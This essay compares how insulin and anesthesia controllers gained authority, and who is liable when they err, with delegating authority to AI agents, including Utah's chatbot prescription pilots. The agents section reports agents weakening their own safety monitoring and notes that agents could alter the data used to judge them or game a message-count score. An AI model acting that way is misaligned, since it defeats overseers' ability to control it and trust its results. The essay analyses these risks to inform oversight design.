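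An anesthesiologist still has large advantages over a patient asleep at home. They can check the patient in other ways, and an overdose does not impair the anesthesiologist's thinking. Their main weakness is divided attention, because they also perform procedures, give other drugs and keep records. The FDA addressed this for Sedasys by barring the person giving sedation from any other task.

At home, patients usually supervise the machine themselves. An insulin overdose can leave them too confused to treat it, and the alarm may not sound if the sensor is faulty. Many users also lack the overnight companion that the 670G study required. A sleeping user is a plausible safeguard against a slow problem that sets off an alarm, such as a blocked infusion set, but a poor one against an overdose.

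Daytime supervision may weaken too. *Can Computing Systems Eventually Disappear?* (2026), a long-term study of people using diabetes technology, found that as systems gave more direct instructions, the evidence for checking those instructions became less central to everyday use. Requiring more interaction may not solve this, because participants found repeated prompts burdensome. Some instead shared their data with relatives and clinicians, which gives someone else a chance to spot a problem.

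### Who is liable for a wrong dose?

No court appears to have settled who must pay when an insulin or anesthesia controller works as designed but delivers a harmful dose. Under general US rules, a clinician can be liable for negligence, such as choosing an unsuitable target or ignoring an alarm, and a manufacturer for a defective design or an inadequate warning.

Whether a claim against the manufacturer can proceed can depend on how the device reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a heart catheter, the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks most state-law claims over a device's design or warnings. Patients can still sue if the company broke a federal requirement. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had allowed such claims over a pacemaker with a 510(k) clearance, largely because the FDA had reviewed its equivalence to an older device and not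 its safety as such.

Someone harmed by the 670G's design would probably find it harder to sue than someone harmed by a controller with a 510(k) clearance, even though the two devices do much the same job. Special controls that set a specific requirement on the point in dispute may still block some claims against the second controller. By moving controllers to a lower risk class, the FDA may have made it easier for patients to sue.

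A new European Union product liability directive explicitly treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It also lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove, which could help a patient who can't examine a secret algorithm.

The clinician's share of the responsibility is less clear. *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (2025), which concerns devices that stimulate nerves, argues that automation means the clinical team intervenes less often but is no less responsible. That is reasonable for an anesthesiologist who is in the room with the patient. A diabetes doctor who sees a patient every three months can't review the roughly 26,000 adjustments an insulin controller makes between visits, so it is fairer to hold the doctor responsible for the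 settings, the training and the choice of patient.

The law article *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence* discusses requiring some autonomous medical AI to work under a doctor's direct oversight, following a supervisory protocol. Such a rule would give an injured patient someone to hold responsible, but it would prevent the injury only if the doctor had the time and information to catch the mistake.

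## What does this record imply for delegating authority to AI agents?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or an insulin pump. The record on drug delivery supports giving agents authority in small steps, but insulin controllers gained authority under conditions that most agents don't meet. Developers can create some of those conditions, mainly by giving an agent fewer tools and setting limits it can't change, but they can't give every task a single number to measure or a safe way to stop.

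### A signal to steer by

*The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes close to drawing the comparison. It classifies 184 of 8,532 registered studies as trials of semi-autonomous or closed-loop systems. These systems have gained their first clinical footholds where a stable signal from the body, such as glucose or depth of anesthesia, can provide continuous feedback. Glucose control also had the benefit of three decades of control theory and an established FDA route, according to the analysis.

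A good signal isn't enough, though. Blood pressure is a faster and more direct signal than glucose, yet insulin loops reached the home first. Home insulin had a clearer route to market and a fallback that is usually safe for hours.

### The conditions, applied to an agent

Suppose a clinic gives an agent access to its email, patient records and appointment system. The table compares that agent with an insulin controller.

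| Condition | Insulin controller | Clinic's agent | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One measured variable | Glucose | No single number covers errors, privacy and missed appointments | No |
| Feedback within minutes or hours | Glucose responds within hours | A wrong appointment surfaces in days, a wrong record perhaps in years | For some tasks |
| Few possible actions | Give more insulin, less or none | Anything the software allows | Can be built |
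| Limits the machine can't change | Dose caps and time-outs | Permissions, which the agent may be able to alter | Can be built, with care |
| Known safe default | Programmed basal rate | Stopping, which may leave a job half done | For some tasks |
| Models for testing | Simulated patients | A copy of the clinic's software with invented patients | Partly |
| Required incident reports | Reports to the FDA | Whatever the law or the contract requires | Can be built |

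The missing measurement is the hardest gap to fill. A sensor can misread glucose for hours, but there is a true value that a fingerstick can check. If the clinic scored its agent on how many messages it answers, the agent could score well by giving quick, bad answers. A controller can't adjust its own sensor, but an agent that can edit records may be able to change the data the clinic uses to judge it.

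Restricting an agent's actions is easier. An agent that can only offer appointment times from a list can't send a patient's file to the wrong address. But as with dosing limits, every restriction also blocks something useful.

Limits work only if the machine can't change them. An insulin controller can't rewrite its dose caps, because all it can produce is a dose. OpenAI, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring. Developers can put the limits in a separate system that the agent has no permission to change, but they have to deny that permission in every tool the agent uses.

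AI agents often lack a safe default too. If the clinic halts its agent partway through moving 500 patient files to a new system, 300 may be in one system and 200 in the other. The developers would have to build a way to undo the move before they could treat stopping as safe.

### Levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) proposes a scale that defines each level by the role left to the user. The last column gives rough equivalents from insulin dosing.

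| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Insulin equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Acts on command | A pump giving a bolus the user entered |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Control-IQ at lunch |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads, but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | The iLet asking whether a meal is larger than usual |
| 4 | Approver | Involves the user only for failures, high risks or required approvals | The 670G proposing a correction dose |
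| 5 | Observer | Does everything, while the user can watch or switch it off | Control-IQ at 3 a.m. |

Autonomy is separate from capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes autonomy as how far an agent acts without the user, and capability as how well it performs on tests. An insulin controller has a lot of autonomy but little capability. A developer can also build a very capable agent and require approval for everything it does.

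Control-IQ appears twice in the table because one device can have different levels of authority over different actions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies this idea to AI that writes, defends and tests software, setting a maximum level of authority for each class of action instead of one level for the whole system. It also separates the operator, who approves individual actions, from the supervisor, who decides which actions need approval. Separate limits for each class of action fit the history of insulin dosing better than a single overall grade does, since regulators let controllers withhold insulin years before allowing controllers to give correction doses.

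*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five levels to sort companies' in-house agents by risk and argues that higher levels need stricter controls. That is a sensible default, but the level alone is a poor guide to danger, which depends as much on how quickly a person would have to step in.

A weakness of Level 4 is that the agent must detect a problem before it can ask for help. An agent that misinterprets what it observes may never ask, like a controller with a faulty sensor. Feng and colleagues also raise the problem of keeping users at this level from approving requests without thinking. Nurses accepted nearly all of LOGIC-Insulin's doses, but that alone doesn't show how carefully they checked them.

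### Language models and insulin doses

Parents already ask chatbots what to do about a child's high glucose. *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia* (Healey, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the answers recommended an immediate correction dose without adequately warning about insulin already given. Across 120 versions of the question, with glucose between 250 and 400 mg/dL, the rate ranged from 34% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for the ChatGPT chat interface, which was tested on 50 of them.

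The failure almost disappeared when the question mentioned a recent bolus or meal. The models can evidently allow for earlier insulin, but they often don't request that information. A pump's controller doesn't need to, because it records the doses it orders. The questions were invented, and nobody tested whether parents would follow the advice or check it against the child's care plan.

Other studies also found doses or advice that could be risky:

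- Murphy, Allshouse and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Action*, compared ChatGPT with clinicians on 60 past cases of diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT's starting dose averaged 13.3 units a day more. The clinicians weren't necessarily right, but they could raise a cautious dose at a later visit.
- In *Personalized Diabetes Treatment Support Using Large Language Models*, five endocrinologists rated 300 recommendations from models trained further on patient records. At least one of the five considered 32 of them potentially risky.
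- *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) supports using language models to explain glucose patterns to patients, but would leave dose changes to clinicians.

*DiabAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents that directly controlled simulated insulin pumps. Each of the 212 tasks lasted three days, and nobody told the agents about meals. The score, out of 100, combined time between about 72 and 144 mg/dL with measures of low glucose and variability. An agent using Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5 with hourly decisions. The open-source OpenAPS algorithm scored 71.2 with decisions every 15 minutes, and agents using four other models scored between 66 and 71. The best agent kept glucose in the target range for about 43 more minutes a day than OpenAPS did.

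One simulated case shows what an agent can add. A nine-year-old's sensor read about 94 mg/dL when her glucose was 50. The agent ordered a fingerstick, gave her carbohydrate, and used its notes to check for the same error the next day. Her glucose was below 70 mg/dL 3.5% of the time, compared with 11% under OpenAPS. Part of this advantage came from giving carbohydrate, which an ordinary controller can't do.

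In the other case, a teenager's infusion set kept leaking. The agent replaced it once, after almost 13 hours, and delivery recovered. When the leak came back, the agent attributed its effects to unreported food or changing insulin needs and went on ordering insulin. It requested 60 boluses in three days, and the pump's rules blocked only one, because it came too soon after the last. She spent 11% of the time in range, compared with 45% under OpenAPS. Several existing insulin systems prompt the user to look for a fault after too long at maximum delivery, and that crude rule might have helped.

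An agent may work best on top of a conventional closed-loop controller. In three further cases, Li and colleagues ran such a controller in the background while the agent made slower decisions. The combination scored 4 to 13 points higher than the controller alone, though they ran each case only once.

*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) relies on the conventional software for safety instead. A language model proposes a dose and explains it, and fixed rules then check the dose against insulin on board, the rate of glucose change and the patient's own limits. The explanation doesn't count as evidence that the dose is safe. Both systems have been tested only in simulations.

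### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

The nearest case with real patients is in Utah, where the state waived licensing rules so that a chatbot from the company Doctronic could renew prescriptions. The service launched in January 2026. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs, none of them insulin. The chatbot checks the existing prescription, asks about symptoms, side effects and other drugs, and either renews the prescription or passes the patient to a doctor. It may not start a drug or change a dose.

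The contract reduces human review in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterward.
3. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

This arrangement has several features that made delegated dosing workable. The chatbot can take only a few actions, and its default is to call a doctor. Doctronic must report complaints, any harm it learns of, and the number of requests the chatbot accepts and denies. Those counts make it possible to calculate how often complaints and harm are reported per request, which can't be done with the FDA's device reports alone.

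But the chatbot doesn't measure the patient. A comment in Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can check the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and the chatbot can't. Feedback can also be slow. Alan Smith, who heads the state medical board, notes in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that blood thinners on the list become dangerous if the patient has since developed a stomach ulcer. The chatbot has to ask to learn of the ulcer.

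The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a state update after about three months, reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. A clinician still had to authorize every request, and this was also true in August, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The available results therefore describe the AI acting as an adviser.

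In the first five months, the chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Doctronic also gives a higher figure, 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it. When the chatbot declined to renew, doctors considered it too cautious 31% of the time, and the company says it can tune the system to approve more.

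Suppose the chatbot renews 1,000 prescriptions a month in phase three, and two doctors would have held back 3% of them for more information. A 5–10% sample would contain only one to three of those 30, and the doctors would see them after the patient had the drug. Most of the 30 might be harmless, since a doctor can want more information without having found a danger.

The test for removing prior review is also small. Even if doctors found no dangerous decision in the first 250 patients, the true rate could be as high as about one in 83. For Sedasys, the FDA wanted a study of 7,430 patients before it would let hospitals use the machine without an anesthesia professional on site. A stricter test was reasonable there because propofol can kill within minutes, but the difference in sample size is still very large.

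Utah set a clearer standard for its second pilot, in which Legion Health's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. According to a Utah Department of Commerce summary, doctors must agree with more than 98% of the AI's decisions on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's results would fall short of the 98% threshold by either count, although the two pilots may calculate agreement differently.

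Utah has since allowed AI to do more. In October 2026 it approved a Nolla Health system that writes first-time acne prescriptions, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Two other new pilots cover refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*). Michelle Mello of Stanford had warned of this kind of expansion in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, though she considered most of Doctronic's drugs low-risk. Utah went from renewals to first prescriptions in nine months, whereas insulin pumps took three years to go from stopping insulin to adding it.

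### Who has to agree

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterward, and called for the program's suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. The two have since set up a joint working group. Supporters of AI prescribing attribute much of the opposition to doctors' economic fears, but that doesn't address Smith's point about ulcers.

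The FDA said in July that it had not authorized any AI chatbot. Doctronic's executives regard their service as medical practice, which states regulate, while some legal experts think it falls under the FDA's jurisdiction. A bill in Congress, H.R. 238, would allow an AI system to prescribe only if the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized it and the state allowed it (Office of Rep. David Schweikert, 2025). The bill has not left committee, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

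### Can a system that plans be given authority in stages?

The best argument for staging is that it doesn't depend on how the machine works. A rule that blocks insulin below 70 mg/dL works the same way whether an equation or a language model proposed the dose. The clinic in the example could let its agent sort messages, then draft replies, then send reminders by itself, adding each power only after staff had checked enough cases.

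The objection to this precedent is that a controller that only computes doses is too unlike a system that plans. Doses add up, so a controller can keep a running total of insulin on board and cap it. An agent's actions combine in less predictable ways. Reading a patient's file and sending an email are both routine, but together they can disclose the file to a stranger. A clinic can prevent that by denying email to any agent that reads files, but it can't foresee every such combination, and an agent that plans may find one that nobody tested.

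Agents also change more than controllers do. An opinion article excerpted by Penn LDI (2026) argues that FDA device review was built for static products and doesn't suit clinical AI that keeps improving. The FDA has cleared insulin controllers that learn each user's needs, which partly contradicts this argument. But Omnipod 5's rule for learning stays fixed, whereas a new version of a language model can behave differently on every task.

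In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low. It attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards. An insulin controller is also safe partly because it can do little, but its abilities stay limited until the manufacturer changes it. When a developer replaces an agent's model with a more capable one, the cases that staff checked under the old model are weaker evidence about the new one. A regulator that grants authority in stages would therefore need to decide which model changes send an agent back to an earlier stage, much as the FDA requires a new filing for significant changes to a controller.
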